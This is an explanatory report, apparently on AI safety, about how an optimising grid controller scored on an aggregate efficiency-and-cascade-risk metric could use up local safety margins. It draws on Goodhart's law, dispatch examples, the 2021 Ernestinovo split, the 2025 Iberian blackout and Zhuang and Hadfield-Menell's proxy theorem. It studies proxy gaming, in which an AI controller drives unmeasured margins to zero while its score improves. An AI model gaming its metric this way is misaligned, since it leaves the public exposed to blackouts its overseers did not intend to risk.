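# How an AI controller can meet its efficiency and cascade-risk targets while eroding local safety margins

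## The controller, its metric and the margins

A controller is a system that repeatedly observes a plant or network and chooses actions to steer it. Examples include a thermostat and the software that decides every few minutes which power stations should run harder. Engineers have to give an optimising controller a score to optimise. For a large network, the score is usually an aggregate metric, one number computed from many parts of the system, such as total cost or the expected number of failures.

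Such a controller can often raise its score by running individual lines and control loops closer to their limits. It then meets its targets for efficiency and for the risk of large failures, but leaves the system less protected against events that nobody foresaw. This is a form of reward misspecification, the AI safety term for a difference between the reward a controller trains on and the true objective, which is what the designers or the public want, whether or not anyone has written it down. The electricity grid is a good worked example because grid engineers measure their safety margins and know roughly what each one costs.

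### What a grid controller observes and changes

Generation and consumption have to match at every moment, and in Europe a steady frequency of 50 hertz shows that they do. Mismatches usually come from poor forecasts of weather or demand, sudden changes at power plants, and unusual flows on the international grid (Steiner, *Artificial intelligence in grid operations*, an article for the Swiss transmission operator Swissgrid). *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) divides a control room's work into collecting data, evaluating the state of the grid, forecasting, scheduling and dispatch. The data include the flow on each line, the voltage at each substation and the position of each switch.

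To change generation, the controller can redispatch (move output from one power station to another to change the flows between them) or curtail (order a wind or solar farm to produce less). It can reroute power by opening and closing switches at substations. To reduce load, it can pay large users to consume less or, as a last resort, disconnect some of them. The number of possible combinations is enormous. ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, handles about 1,250 generating units, according to its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025).

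To rank the combinations, suppose the designers choose this score:

J = efficiency − w × estimated cascade probability

Efficiency might be the money saved per hour against some reference schedule. The cascade probability is the chance that a chain of failures starts within a stated period, here one hour. A model has to estimate it because no instrument can measure it. The weight w converts that probability into money. If w is €500 million, a schedule that saves €10,000 an hour at an estimated risk of 1 in 100,000 scores 10,000 − 5,000 = 5,000. A schedule that saves €14,000 at a risk of 1.6 in 100,000 scores 14,000 − 8,000 = 6,000, so the controller picks the riskier one, which may be sensible if w is right.

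J is a proxy objective, the measure the controller actually optimises. Choi gives the operator four aims of reliability, stability, affordability and resilience, and uses resilience to mean restoring service quickly after a fault. J has no term for restoration. It also gives the same weight to a cascade that blacks out one town as to one that blacks out a country, which matters because very large blackouts are more common than a bell curve would predict. J also has no term for any individual line.

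### How one lost line can start a cascade

Suppose a city imports 180 megawatts (MW) of power over three identical lines, each able to carry 100 MW. Electricity divides among parallel paths according to their impedance, so each line carries 60 MW. If a storm knocks out one line, the other two carry 90 MW each, so neither overloads and the outage doesn't spread.

Suppose the controller now raises the import to 240 MW because the distant power is cheap. Each line carries 80 MW, well below its 100 MW rating, and no alarm sounds. If one line fails, the remaining two carry 120 MW each. An overloaded line heats up, stretches and sags, and may touch a tree if its protective relay doesn't disconnect it first. Once either happens, the last line must carry all 240 MW. It trips almost at once, and the city loses all its imports.

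That is a cascade, a sequence of failures in which each one loads other components and makes further failures more likely. Operators may have a few minutes between the first failure and the second, because metal takes time to heat, and they can use that time to start local plants or cut demand. Real networks are more complicated than this one because their lines differ, lost flow spreads unevenly, and the worst overload can occur far from the original fault.

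### The kinds of local safety margin

A local safety margin is how far one component or loop is from the point where it fails or becomes unstable. The simplest kind is distance to a physical limit. A line's thermal margin is its rating minus its flow, so each line in the example has 40 MW of margin when the city imports 180 MW and 20 MW when it imports 240 MW. Operators also keep each substation's voltage within a band around its nominal value, say 5% either way. A harder limit beyond that band is the level of demand at which the voltage collapses because the lines cannot deliver any more power. The distance to that level, in megawatts of extra demand, is another margin.

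Redundancy is a property of a group of components. The N-1 criterion requires a grid to stay within its limits after the loss of any single component. If one of n identical parallel lines of rating c fails, the others must carry the whole import, so the import may not exceed (n − 1) × c, which is 200 MW for the city. At exactly 200 MW, each line still has 33 MW of thermal margin, but the N-1 criterion is a binding limit, meaning a constraint that the chosen operating point touches, with no margin left. One more megawatt would violate the criterion, although every reading in the control room would still look healthy. N-1 also gives no guarantee if two lines fail in the same storm.

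Feedback loops also have margins. A loop repeatedly measures an error and acts to shrink it, but each correction arrives a little late. If a disturbance oscillates at a frequency where the loop's total lag is 180 degrees, or half a cycle, the correction pushes in the same direction as the error. The gain margin is the factor by which the loop's gain, or strength, could rise before such an oscillation sustains itself. The phase margin is the extra lag, in degrees, that would sustain an oscillation at the frequency where the gain equals one.

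A battery controller can be made to respond faster at the expense of its stability margins. Suppose it changes the battery's output at a rate of k times the measured error, and the measurement arrives τ seconds late. The gain margin is then π/(2kτ), and the phase margin is 90 degrees minus kτ, with kτ converted from radians to degrees. With a delay of half a second and k = 1 per second, the gain margin is 3.1 and the phase margin is 61 degrees. Doubling k makes the battery respond to errors twice as fast, which would look good in most performance statistics, but it cuts the gain margin to 1.6 and the phase margin to 33 degrees. The slower loop stays stable with delays up to about 1.6 seconds and the faster one only up to about 0.8, so a congested communications link that the slower loop would tolerate can make the faster one oscillate.

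### Why a margin looks like waste

When nothing fails, the margin is paid-for capacity that goes unused. Under N-1 the city may import 200 MW over lines that could carry 300. If it could use the other 100 MW, and imported power is €40 per megawatt-hour cheaper than power from a local plant, leaving that capacity idle costs €4,000 an hour. This cost appears in each day's accounts, but the margin is useful only when something fails. Even then the benefit is hard to see in the data, because a day on which the margin absorbed a failure looks much like any other.

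Some of those failures are foreseeable, such as the loss of a line, and a good model includes them. Much of a margin's value is in protecting against errors the model omits, such as an out-of-date rating, a wrongly set relay or a sensor that has drifted. Such errors can last a long time. ERCOT traced most of the price anomalies in its real-time market to faulty input data, and found that some problems could go unnoticed for more than six months. If a line rating stayed out of date for that long, a controller would rely on headroom that did not exist, and spare capacity beyond the calculated minimum would absorb the mistake.

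Margins can shrink without any optimising controller. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (Koster, 2025), a thesis based partly on observation in the control room of the Dutch operator TenneT, describes operators working within tighter margins because wind and solar output is volatile and the network is congested. They already balance cost against risk by hand, and sometimes settle for a worse solution because they don't have time to look for a better one. A narrow margin on a real grid is therefore poor evidence, on its own, that an algorithm reduced it.

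An optimising controller adds steady pressure to reduce these margins. They affect J only through the estimated cascade probability, and an optimiser tends to use up margin that does not improve its score.

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

The general form of this problem is known as Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, observed that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". People now use the term more loosely to mean that a measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once someone optimises it. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, object that this loose version conflates several mechanisms. They describe a regulator that has a true goal G but can act only on a proxy M, and that permits only those states of the system in which M exceeds some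 threshold. For the grid controller, the proxy is J. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways in which M can stop tracking G.

In the regressional variant, selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for the proxy's errors. If a thousand switching plans are equally risky and the model's estimate for each is off by a random amount, the plan with the lowest estimated risk is the one whose risk the model underestimates most. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this variant unavoidable whenever the metric is inexact.

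In the extremal variant, optimisation pushes the system into conditions where the old relationship between the metric and the goal no longer holds. Engineers might fit a risk model to years of data from lines at half load, and the controller might then run those lines at 95% of their rating, where sag and relay settings start to matter.

The causal variant can occur even when the original data contain no error, because the regulator's own intervention breaks the link between the measure and the goal. For example, light flow on a well-instrumented line may have been a reliable sign that the region was under little stress, until a controller reduced that flow by switching power onto neighbouring lines with no sensors.

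In the adversarial variant, other agents with their own goals influence the metric or work around it. For example, a plant owner who learns that the controller counts declared reserve capacity as safety can declare more reserve than the plant could deliver.

The four often occur together. According to Manheim and Garrabrant, how much they matter depends on how strongly the proxy is optimised. Software that searches thousands of switching plans every five minutes optimises it much more strongly than an operator with a few minutes and a handful of options.

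### What AI does in grid operation in 2025 and 2026

No operator discussed here reports running a controller that sets generation, switching and load together against a score like J, so this report treats the fully autonomous grid controller as a hypothetical case. Real deployments are narrower, and most leave the decision with a person. Verdantix's *Market Insight*, a consultancy summary of the field, reports that adoption is speeding up in forecasting and planning but is still limited in real-time autonomous control for security, regulatory and operational reasons. Auditing is another obstacle, since most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why, according to one expert interviewed in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026).

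Forecasting is the most established use of AI in grid operation. ERCOT uses tools that predict how much charge the state's batteries will hold and how much power large flexible users will draw, from two hours to a week ahead. As of August 2025 it listed real-time optimisation only as a possibility, in the form of security-constrained optimal power flow, which looks for the best dispatch that still respects the grid's limits after each of a list of failures. This calculation is so slow that ERCOT has to restrict the studies it runs in real time, and machine learning might allow more of them. A faster calculation could protect margins by checking more failures.

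Study tools prepare work for engineers. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an American research body, has built an assistant called Raphson. It drafts a scope of work for an engineer to approve, sets up batches of simulations and writes up the results for review (EPRI, 2026). Walton (2026) reports in *Machine Learning Curves* that ERCOT and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology are working on machine learning for planning new grid connections. Larson (2026) reports in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* that the US Department of Energy is funding similar tools, some meant to support operators in real time.

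Tools that advise operators come closer to controlling the grid. TenneT's GridOptions recommends ways to relieve congestion, and Koster describes it as one-directional assistance to a human operator. The British system operator had a comparable project for choosing network configurations, and NESO's *Network Topology Optimisation* (2025) records a five-month discovery phase that produced recommendations for engineers. A European consortium that includes the French operator RTE was still testing its code in early 2026, and AI4REALNET (2026) describes a plan to combine the components on a machine at RTE that April.

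Other systems have controlled only simulated grids. NS Energy reports that the German utility Stadtwerk am See helped develop prototype AI controllers for low-voltage networks and simulated their operation with data from an industrial estate. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* reports a more worrying result from thousands of simulations of a grid with several operators. As RAND's researchers gave AI to more of the operators, the performance of the whole grid began to slip, because operators with AI made moves that the others could neither interpret nor respond to in time.

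The clearest case of automatic control in service is in Switzerland. In May 2025 Swissgrid turned an advice tool that its control room had hardly used into the Optimizer Autopilot, which buys balancing energy, the power that corrects a mismatch between generation and consumption. It does not switch lines. The autopilot forecasts the mismatch, then chooses the cheapest mix of automatic reserve, which costs the most, and two slower, cheaper products. Steiner writes that system operators keep an overview and regularly check the results.

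Swissgrid's *BGM Partner Meeting 2025* (2025), a set of slides for market participants, compares the autopilot with the company's human operators. The autopilot carried out 96% of activations. The average forecast error fell from 81 to 51 MW, and projected annual costs fell from €256 million to €198 million. Use of the automatic reserve dropped by about 28%, and use of the cheaper products rose by about 26%. Counter-activations, which are orders that offset earlier ones, rose by a tenth. Swissgrid commented that the autopilot can take "the riskier, but economically optimal path".

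The risk here appears to be buying energy and then paying to offset it, rather than eroding margins. The controller may even have left more of the fast reserve free, since Swissgrid's *Optimizer Autopilot* page explains that the company keeps automatic reserve for critical situations, and the controller avoids using it because of its cost. This scarce protection happens to be expensive, so a purely monetary metric helps preserve it, but thermal margin on a line has no such price unless someone sets one.

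Swissgrid also expected trouble of the kind Goodhart described. Balance groups are companies responsible for matching their own supply and demand, and from January 2026 a new price rule rewards them for being out of balance in the direction that helps the grid. A group that sees a shortage may therefore step in just as the autopilot buys energy to cover it, and the two corrections together overshoot. The forecasting model was trained on two years of data in which groups had no such incentive, so it could not predict their reaction. Swissgrid proposed adding a model trained on recent data and a further layer that combines the two models. The case fits the adversarial variant only loosely, because the groups mean no harm and the change in the price rule, rather than the autopilot's own optimising, threatened the old regularity.

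## How an aggregate statistic hides a weak point

Many states of a network can produce the same value of an aggregate metric, and a controller scored on that metric can choose any of them. For example, four lines, each with a limit of 100 MW, might together carry 280 MW. The load could be even, with 70 MW on each line, or uneven, with 60, 60, 62 and 98 MW. Mean loading is 70% in both cases, but the smallest margin is 30 MW when the load is even and 2 MW when it is uneven.

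Anyone who looked at the four readings separately would worry about the line at 98 MW. A controller that minimises cost while keeping mean loading at 70% will choose this uneven state if it saves even one euro an hour. Impedance limits how power can divide among the lines, but redispatch and switching still leave many states with the same mean.

### Linear and convex models of risk

The grid controller's score J also includes an estimated cascade probability. Whether this solves the problem depends on the shape of the risk model. Suppose the model assigns each line a risk proportional to its loading and adds up the four risks. The total then depends only on the sum of the loads, which is 280 MW in both states, so J includes the same risk penalty for each and the controller chooses between them on cost alone.

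In reality the risk on a line probably rises faster as it nears its limit. A line at 60% can take over some of a failed neighbour's flow, while a small surge can overload a line at 98%. A curve that steepens like this is convex, and Jensen's inequality applies to it. For a convex function f and loadings x₁ to xₙ,

[f(x₁) + … + f(xₙ)] / n ≥ f([x₁ + … + xₙ] / n)

In a convex model, the mean of the risks is at least as large as the risk at the mean loading. If the risk curve steepens everywhere, the two are equal only when all the loadings are equal. Among states with a mean loading of 70%, the safest state in the model is the one with every line at 70%, because moving 10 MW from a lightly loaded line to a heavily loaded one adds more risk to the second line than it removes from the first.

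The table compares three risk models. Each divides every line's loading by its limit, raises the result to a power and sums over the lines. The units are arbitrary, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

| Loads (MW) | Mean loading | Smallest margin | Linear risk | Squared | Tenth power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70, 70, 70, 70 | 70% | 30 MW | 2.80 | 1.96 | 0.11 |
| 60, 60, 62, 98 | 70% | 2 MW | 2.80 | 2.06 | 0.84 |

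Both convex models rank the states correctly, but the squared model makes the uneven state only 5% riskier, and a modest saving would outweigh that. The tenth-power model makes the uneven state more than seven times as risky. Modeled risk therefore has to rise with loading about as steeply as the real risk does, and convexity alone doesn't ensure this. Even a very steep curve can't distinguish the two states if engineers average the loadings before applying it, because both states then get the risk of a line at 70%.

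### Four ways to lose the information

The figure for the four lines is an average over different places. A total can hide a weak point in the same way, because a region can have plenty of reserve overall while a congested line keeps most of it from reaching the place that needs it. In a simulated highway merge, a trained traffic controller kept mean speed high by leaving some cars waiting on the ramp.

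Averaging over time hides short excursions. A line that carries 60 MW for 57 minutes and 120 MW for three has an hourly mean of 63 MW, but a relay may disconnect it during the three minutes of overload. Similarly, a requirement to stay within a limit 99% of the time allows more than 14 minutes of violation a day, and those minutes may fall when the grid is under most stress.

A weighted sum lets a surplus of one quantity offset a shortage of another at a fixed rate. Suppose a security score averages a grid's voltage support and its inertia (the resistance of heavy spinning generators to sudden changes in frequency), each as a percentage of what the grid needs. A grid with 140% of the inertia it needs and 70% of the voltage support scores 105%, which looks like a pass. But surplus inertia cannot hold down a rising voltage, so it doesn't make up for the missing voltage support.

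Any score based on cascade probability counts events but ignores their size. If a grid goes from a 1% daily chance of losing 10 MW of supply to a 0.1% daily chance of losing 10,000 MW, the probability falls tenfold, but the expected loss rises a hundredfold, from 0.1 to 10 MW a day. The change would improve J. Whether control actually shifts a grid from small cascades to large ones over the years is a separate empirical question.

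### The busbar coupler at Ernestinovo

On 8 January 2021 the synchronised grid of continental Europe split in two after a busbar coupler tripped in Ernestinovo, a substation in Croatia. ENTSO-E (2021), the association of Europe's transmission operators, published the official investigation. The coupler was a switch joining two busbars, the heavy conductors to which a substation's lines connect. It had an alarm at 1,920 amperes and a relay that opened it if the current stayed above 2,080 amperes for five seconds.

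Demand was high in the colder west and low in the Balkans, where the weather was warm and the Orthodox Christmas holiday had just ended. About 5.8 gigawatts (GW) flowed north-west across what became the line of separation, much of it through Ernestinovo.

The Croatian operator, HOPS, did monitor the coupler's current, which set off more than 50 low-level alarms between noon and one o'clock. The dispatchers checked the forecast, which showed no significant further rise, and decided to keep watching.

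The automatic N-1 checks never simulated the loss of the coupler. The forecasting model treated the two busbars as a single node, so it omitted the coupler, and the real-time software left coupler outages out of its list of failures. Staff did calculate by hand what the coupler would carry if the most critical line failed. The result was 1,930 amperes, slightly above the alarm level but below the trip setting, and HOPS considered it acceptable.

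Just after 14:00 the current rose from 1,736 to 1,931 amperes within a minute. The control centres discussed moving a line to the other busbar, but the coupler tripped at 14:04:26, before they could act. Its flow shifted to two transformers, which tripped about two seconds later. A Serbian line tripped 23 seconds after the coupler, and then lines disconnected all the way from Romania to the Dalmatian coast.

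Investigators later repeated the N-1 checks with the coupler included. They still found no violation using the forecasts, because the forecast flows were too low. When they used real-time data, they found that losing the coupler would load the Serbian line to about 130% of its limit, and that losing the line would overload the coupler by a similar amount. ENTSO-E warns that the Croatian real-time model covered too small an area and exaggerated these figures, but concludes that including the coupler would probably have revealed the danger in time to act.

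The substation also provides a real counterpart to the four lines. A second line to Hungary had been out of service since 5 January. If it had been running, staff would have connected it to the other busbar, and the coupler would have carried about 600 amperes less. They kept the existing arrangement partly because the N-1 checks showed no violation, but those checks could not measure the coupler's margin.

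Trade at the borders also looked normal. ENTSO-E's *Continental Europe Synchronous Area Separation on 08 January 2021* (2021), the executive summary of the investigation, found that scheduled trade did not exceed the permitted capacity at any of the affected borders. But in the last few minutes before the split, the physical flow exceeded the schedules by almost 700 MW, summed over the nearby borders.

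The grid had another weak point besides the coupler. According to the same summary, the large flow across the continent and the low stability margin it left were crucial to the event. Operators did not usually assess that margin in detail, either in planning or in real time, so checking every local current limit would still have missed part of the danger. No AI controller was involved; people made the decisions, and conventional relays opened the circuits.

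### The Iberian blackout

The failure on 28 April 2025 was far larger. *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026) puts the number of people who lost supply at 55 million, nearly all in Spain and Portugal. Yet the usual system-wide checks had looked good that morning. EPRI (2025) notes that the system had plenty of inertia and enough reserves to cover the sudden loss of 2 GW, equal to two nuclear units. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish operator, also reported inertia above the level ENTSO-E recommends.

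Red Eléctrica had an interest in that finding because its own conduct was under scrutiny, but the official panel agreed that inertia was not the problem. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), by the British energy research centre UKERC, quotes the panel's conclusion that even much higher inertia would not have kept Iberia synchronised with the rest of Europe. The panel blamed ineffective voltage control.

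Voltage depends on reactive power, which is energy that flows back and forth between the grid and its equipment without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage, and lightly loaded lines raise it. As Bialek explains, reactive power does not travel well over long distances, so each area needs its own support. Only ten conventional plants were providing that support in Spain that day, and few of them were in the south-west, where most of the wind and solar capacity stood. A national total of the support available would not have shown this regional shortage.

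Spanish wind and solar plants could have helped, but the rules required them to absorb reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, regardless of the voltage. When their output fell, they absorbed less, and the voltage rose.

In the half hour before the collapse, operators dealt with two episodes of oscillation by reconnecting lines and reducing exports. These measures damped the oscillations but also left the lines more lightly loaded, which pushed the voltage up. The average thermal margin of the lines increased while the grid's voltage margin shrank, so a controller scored on mean line loading would have scored better.

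From 12:32 the voltage climbed quickly. A transformer near Granada tripped, disconnecting 355 MW of generation, and another 1,655 MW disconnected within about 20 seconds. The lost generation had been absorbing some of the reactive power, so each loss raised the voltage further. When the frequency fell, automatic defences disconnected customers. According to Bialek, this made the overvoltage worse, although blocking the defences would not have prevented the blackout.

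Operators could see the transmission voltages, which stayed below the Spanish limit of 435 kilovolts until the final seconds, but not how close the plants were to disconnecting. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a summary of the panel's final report, describes the gap between the highest permitted voltage and the voltage that forces plants to disconnect as very small or non-existent. Some plants tripped while the voltage was still within the legal limit because their protection was set below it.

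According to pv magazine, operators also could not see in real time the difference between the reactive power they required and the amount plants supplied. Small rooftop solar systems were largely unmonitored.

Averaging over time can also hide a weak point. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a set of slides for the press, explains that conventional plants had to match their reactive power target at least 75% of the time. The rule didn't specify how they should respond to a fast change, and it set no financial penalty for falling short. Some plants missed even the 75%, but one that met it could still have been off target for six hours a day, including when its response was most needed.

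The European scale for classifying incidents can also miss brief voltage violations. *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026), a blog post with an excerpt from the panel's report, records that the voltage in Spain was more than 10% above nominal for 16 seconds. The scale recognises a voltage violation only after 30 seconds, so none counted. That did little harm here, because the scale is for reporting and the blackout itself fell into its most severe class. But a controller scored on the number of recorded voltage violations would have had a perfect score until the blackout.

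Engineers knew about at least part of the weakness. According to UKERC, the Spanish operator had already identified the lack of voltage control from renewables and was waiting for regulators to approve a change. Agora Energiewende, a German think tank, argues that Spain's stability margins had narrowed over time without anyone addressing the problem. Some specialists understood the weakness, but the rules and routine checks did not cover it.

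ENTSO-E (2026) attributes the blackout to many interacting factors, so better monitoring might not have prevented it. None of the accounts cited here blames an AI controller, and staff switched the reactors (coils that absorb reactive power) by hand. Ordinary automation did contribute, since investigators traced the first oscillation to a renewable plant's control system.

### What a good enough aggregate would have to contain

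A critic could reply that this argument applies only to badly chosen aggregates, and that the solution is to choose better ones. The minimum margin over all components, for example, distinguishes the even state (30 MW) from the uneven one (2 MW). A full expected cost would count a large blackout as worse than a small one.

The minimum margin is an improvement, but it can reveal a weak point only if its list of components and limits includes the relevant ones. At Ernestinovo, the list would have had to include the coupler and its relay setting. In Spain, it would have had to include the voltages at which plants actually disconnected, including plants with wrong settings. The minimum margin would also have to cover the grid's state after each plausible failure, as N-1 does, and use the worst moment of each period instead of the mean.

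Margins in megawatts, kilovolts and degrees need a common scale too. One option is to divide each margin by how far the quantity tends to move before anyone can respond. At 14:00 the coupler's current was 344 amperes, or about 17%, below its trip setting. That margin was less comfortable than the percentage suggests, because the current rose by 195 amperes in the next minute.

Even the minimum margin across all lines doesn't show how many lines are close to failure. Loads of 42, 42, 98 and 98 MW have the same mean as the earlier states and the same 2 MW minimum margin as the uneven one, but now two lines are close to failure. A controller required only to keep the minimum at 2 MW could load more lines to 98 MW without affecting its score.

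Full expected cost is the better candidate in principle. It is the sum, over every possible course of events, of its probability multiplied by its cost:

expected cost = Σ p(s) × C(s)

The objection is correct that this number would be the true objective if the probabilities and costs were right and the public cared only about expected cost.

The cost C(s) would have to reflect more than the megawatts lost. A 1% daily chance of losing 1,000 MW and a 0.1% chance of losing 10,000 MW have the same expected loss, 10 MW a day, but the larger blackout is probably more than ten times as harmful. In 2025 several Spanish regions failed to restart on their own and had to draw power from neighbouring zones, which is harder when those zones have also lost power. A count of cascades would record the 2021 split and the 2025 blackout as one event each, despite their different durations. The split lasted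 about an hour and led France and Italy to disconnect roughly 1,700 MW of industrial customers who had agreed to it, while parts of Spain waited up to 16 hours for power in 2025.

The probabilities are harder still to estimate, because the sum has to include combinations of failures. A network with 1,000 components has 1,000 single failures, 499,500 pairs and about 166 million sets of three. The 2021 cascade began with one such set of three, the coupler and the two transformers. ENTSO-E considered that the Serbian operator could not have been expected to include this set in its own checks. The 2025 blackout was Europe's first caused by a cascade of overvoltage trips, so operators had no past cases from which to estimate the probability of one.

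## Why optimisation uses up margin that the metric does not value

A controller will move towards a fragile state only if that state scores better. On a grid it often does, because spare capacity costs money. The argument that a controller will use up its margins has three premises:

1. Keeping the margin costs something that the metric counts.
2. The metric credits the margin with less than it costs.
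3. The controller can exchange the margin for something the metric counts.

If all three conditions hold, every small cut in the margin raises the score, so the controller keeps cutting until it reaches a limit that someone enforces.

The second premise can hold even when the metric includes safety, as J does through its estimated cascade probability. The controller responds to how much that estimate changes when a single margin shrinks by a megawatt, and this change may be tiny even if the safety term is large.

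### A dispatch example

A town needs 150 MW. Remote power costs €20 per megawatt-hour and arrives over a line with a limit of 100 MW, while local power costs €50. Filling the line costs 100 × 20 + 50 × 50 = €4,500 an hour. Keeping 20 MW of the line free costs 80 × 20 + 70 × 50 = €5,100. The margin therefore costs €600 an hour, or €30 for each megawatt, and with a margin of m megawatts the hourly bill is

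cost = 4,500 + 30m

A controller that minimises this cost sets m to zero. Suppose the designers add a flat credit of €29 an hour for each megawatt of margin, which values a 20 MW margin at €580 an hour. The controller still fills the line because each megawatt of margin costs €30 an hour, but with a credit of €31 it would leave the line empty.

The cascade term in J works in a similar way, except that its credit varies with the flow. With the earlier weight of €500 million per cascade, a megawatt of margin is worth its €30 cost only if it lowers the estimated hourly probability by at least 6 in 100 million. Suppose the estimate rises with the tenth power of the line's loading and reaches 5 in 10 million when the line is full. The penalty at full load is then €250 an hour. The last megawatt accounts for about €25 of that, which is less than €30, so the controller fills the line. If the estimate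 at full load is 1 in a million instead, the last megawatt adds about €50 to the penalty. The controller then backs off to about 94.5 MW, where the next megawatt would add exactly €30, and this leaves 5.5 MW of margin. The first version of J leaves no margin, although its risk curve is also steep.

The controller can also use up this margin while lowering its estimate of cascade probability. In the first version, suppose that 20 MW of extra margin on another line costs €100 an hour and lowers the estimate by 1 in a million. The controller buys that margin and gives up the 20 MW on the town's line, which saves €600 an hour and raises the estimate by about 0.45 in a million. Costs fall by €500 an hour and the estimate falls by about 0.55 in a million, but the town's line has no margin left.

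### Shadow prices

Economists call the €30 the shadow price of the line's limit. Potomac Economics' *How Do Electricity Prices Reflect Transmission Congestion?* defines it as the change in total production cost from relieving the constraint by one megawatt. If the town's line could carry 101 MW, the bill would fall from €4,500 to €4,470.

*Large Fluctuations in Locational Marginal Prices* (2020) notes that, in the standard dispatch problem, a line below its limit has a shadow price of zero. At night, when the town needs only 60 MW, the line carries all of it and keeps 40 MW of margin, because there is no local power left to replace. The controller therefore leaves a comfortable margin when demand is low but none when it is high.

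The plant's capacity can be the binding limit instead of the line's. If the remote plant could produce only 90 MW, the line would keep 10 MW of margin, and the plant's capacity would have the shadow price of €30. *Shadow Pricing in Transient Stability-Constrained Optimal Power Flow* (2026) gives the general relation for a plant at its upper limit, where the local electricity price equals the plant's marginal cost plus the shadow price of that limit. In this example, the local price of €50 is the sum of the €20 marginal cost and the €30 shadow price.

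In a meshed network, keeping margin on a line can cost far more than the difference in cost between two plants' power. Teaching slides from PSERC, an American research centre for power systems, give an example in which a congested line carries two thirds of any change in plant A's output and one third of any change in plant B's. A's power costs $50 and B's costs $70. To take one megawatt off the line, operators must shift three megawatts of production from A to B, at an extra $20 each. The shadow price of the line's capacity is therefore $60, three times the difference in cost between the plants. A cost-minimising controller gains most from using up margin on lines like this one, where freeing capacity takes a lot of redispatch.

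Dispatch software has worked this way for years without any AI. ISO-NE (2024), the grid operator for New England, gives the objective as minimising production cost and lists the line limits among the constraints. A line therefore adds nothing to the objective whether it runs at 60% or 99% of its limit. This is defensible because engineers build much of the protection into the limits. *Congestion Price Uncertainty From Interconnection Queue by Monte Carlo Sampling* (2026) explains that security constraints add further flow limits for each listed outage. The controller runs up to those limits as well. For the city with three lines, it would import the full 200 MW that N-1 allows, keeping only the thermal margin that the rule requires.

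An optimiser may exceed even an enforced limit if the penalty is low enough. American operators run economic dispatch every five minutes and treat the thermal limits of lines as soft constraints, which the software may violate at a penalty (*Optimization Learning*, 2025). If the penalty on the town's line were €25 for each excess megawatt, importing all 150 MW would cost €4,250 an hour (€3,000 for the power and €1,250 in penalties), less than the €4,500 it costs to respect the limit. The limit holds only if the penalty is higher than the shadow price.

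ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, caps the shadow prices of line limits, and the state regulator has to approve the caps (*Methodology for Setting Maximum Shadow Prices for Network and Power Balance Constraints*, 2025). The caps allow high prices. ERCOT's *NPRR Comments* (2025), a filing on proposed rule changes, records a constraint with a shadow price of just under $3,500 per megawatt-hour on the morning of 19 February 2025. A penalty that large would easily keep the flow on the town's line within its rating. But ERCOT classes some constraints as ones that dispatch cannot resolve, and it reviews them every year, according to its notice *Change to maximum shadow prices for constraints previously determined as irresolvable* (2025).

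### Why linear programmes settle at corners

The town's dispatch is a small linear programme, which means its cost and limits are all linear. The dispatches that satisfy the limits form a shape with flat sides and corners. From any point inside the shape, the optimiser can lower the cost by moving in some direction until it reaches a limit. It can then move along that limit, still lowering the cost, until it reaches a corner where no permitted move lowers the cost further. Sometimes a whole edge ties for cheapest, including the corners at its ends. The town's possible dispatches run from all-local power to a full line, and the cheapest is at the end where the line is full.

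Not every line on a grid ends up full. With n plants to schedule, a corner has at least n binding constraints. One is that supply must equal demand, and most of the rest are plants running at their maximum or minimum. In the simplest models, if k line limits bind, k + 1 plants usually run between their maximum and minimum. Even a grid the size of ERCOT's, with ten congested lines, would have only about eleven such plants. All the other lines would keep some margin, because the optimiser uses it up only where that saves money, typically on the routes between cheap power and heavy demand.

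In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), the computer scientist Stuart Russell extended the point beyond linear problems. He wrote that if an objective depends on only some of the variables a system controls, the system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". This does not always happen, and later work has tried to establish when it does and when it causes harm.

### The model of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell

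*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world by L attributes, s₁ to s_L. People's true utility U increases with every attribute, but the attributes compete for limited resources. A state is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is continuous and increases with every attribute. Each attribute also has a minimum value bᵢ. A robot changes the state step by step to increase a proxy that depends on only J of the attributes, with J < L, until the proxy can go no higher.

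The town fits this model with two attributes: the hourly saving compared with all-local power and the margin on the line. Each megawatt of margin reduces the possible saving by €30, so the constraint is saving + 30 × margin ≤ 3,000, and neither can fall below zero. For a controller scored on cost, the saving is the proxy and the margin is an unmentioned attribute.

Theorem 1 covers any continuous proxy that strictly increases in each attribute it includes. If the robot's sequence of states converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. To see why, suppose the final state left some omitted attribute k above its minimum. Lowering k slightly would free resources, because C rises with every attribute, and would leave the proxy unchanged. The robot could use those resources to slightly increase an attribute that the proxy includes. The new state would be feasible and score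 higher, so the final state could not have been the best.

This is the three-premise argument for the case where the margin adds exactly nothing to the metric. The dispatch example extends it to the case where the margin adds a small amount. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call the theorem's result "not surprising" and add that the end state "may not even be suboptimal". Running a line at its limit is bad only if the lost margin was worth more than the money saved.

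Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content online. It has four attributes: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is their sum, and the sum of their squares may not exceed 100. The system starts with high diversity and well-being, and its proxy counts only revenue and engagement. As it optimises, true utility first rises, then levels off and falls. They tried every pair of attributes as the proxy, and each eventually left people worse off than at the start.

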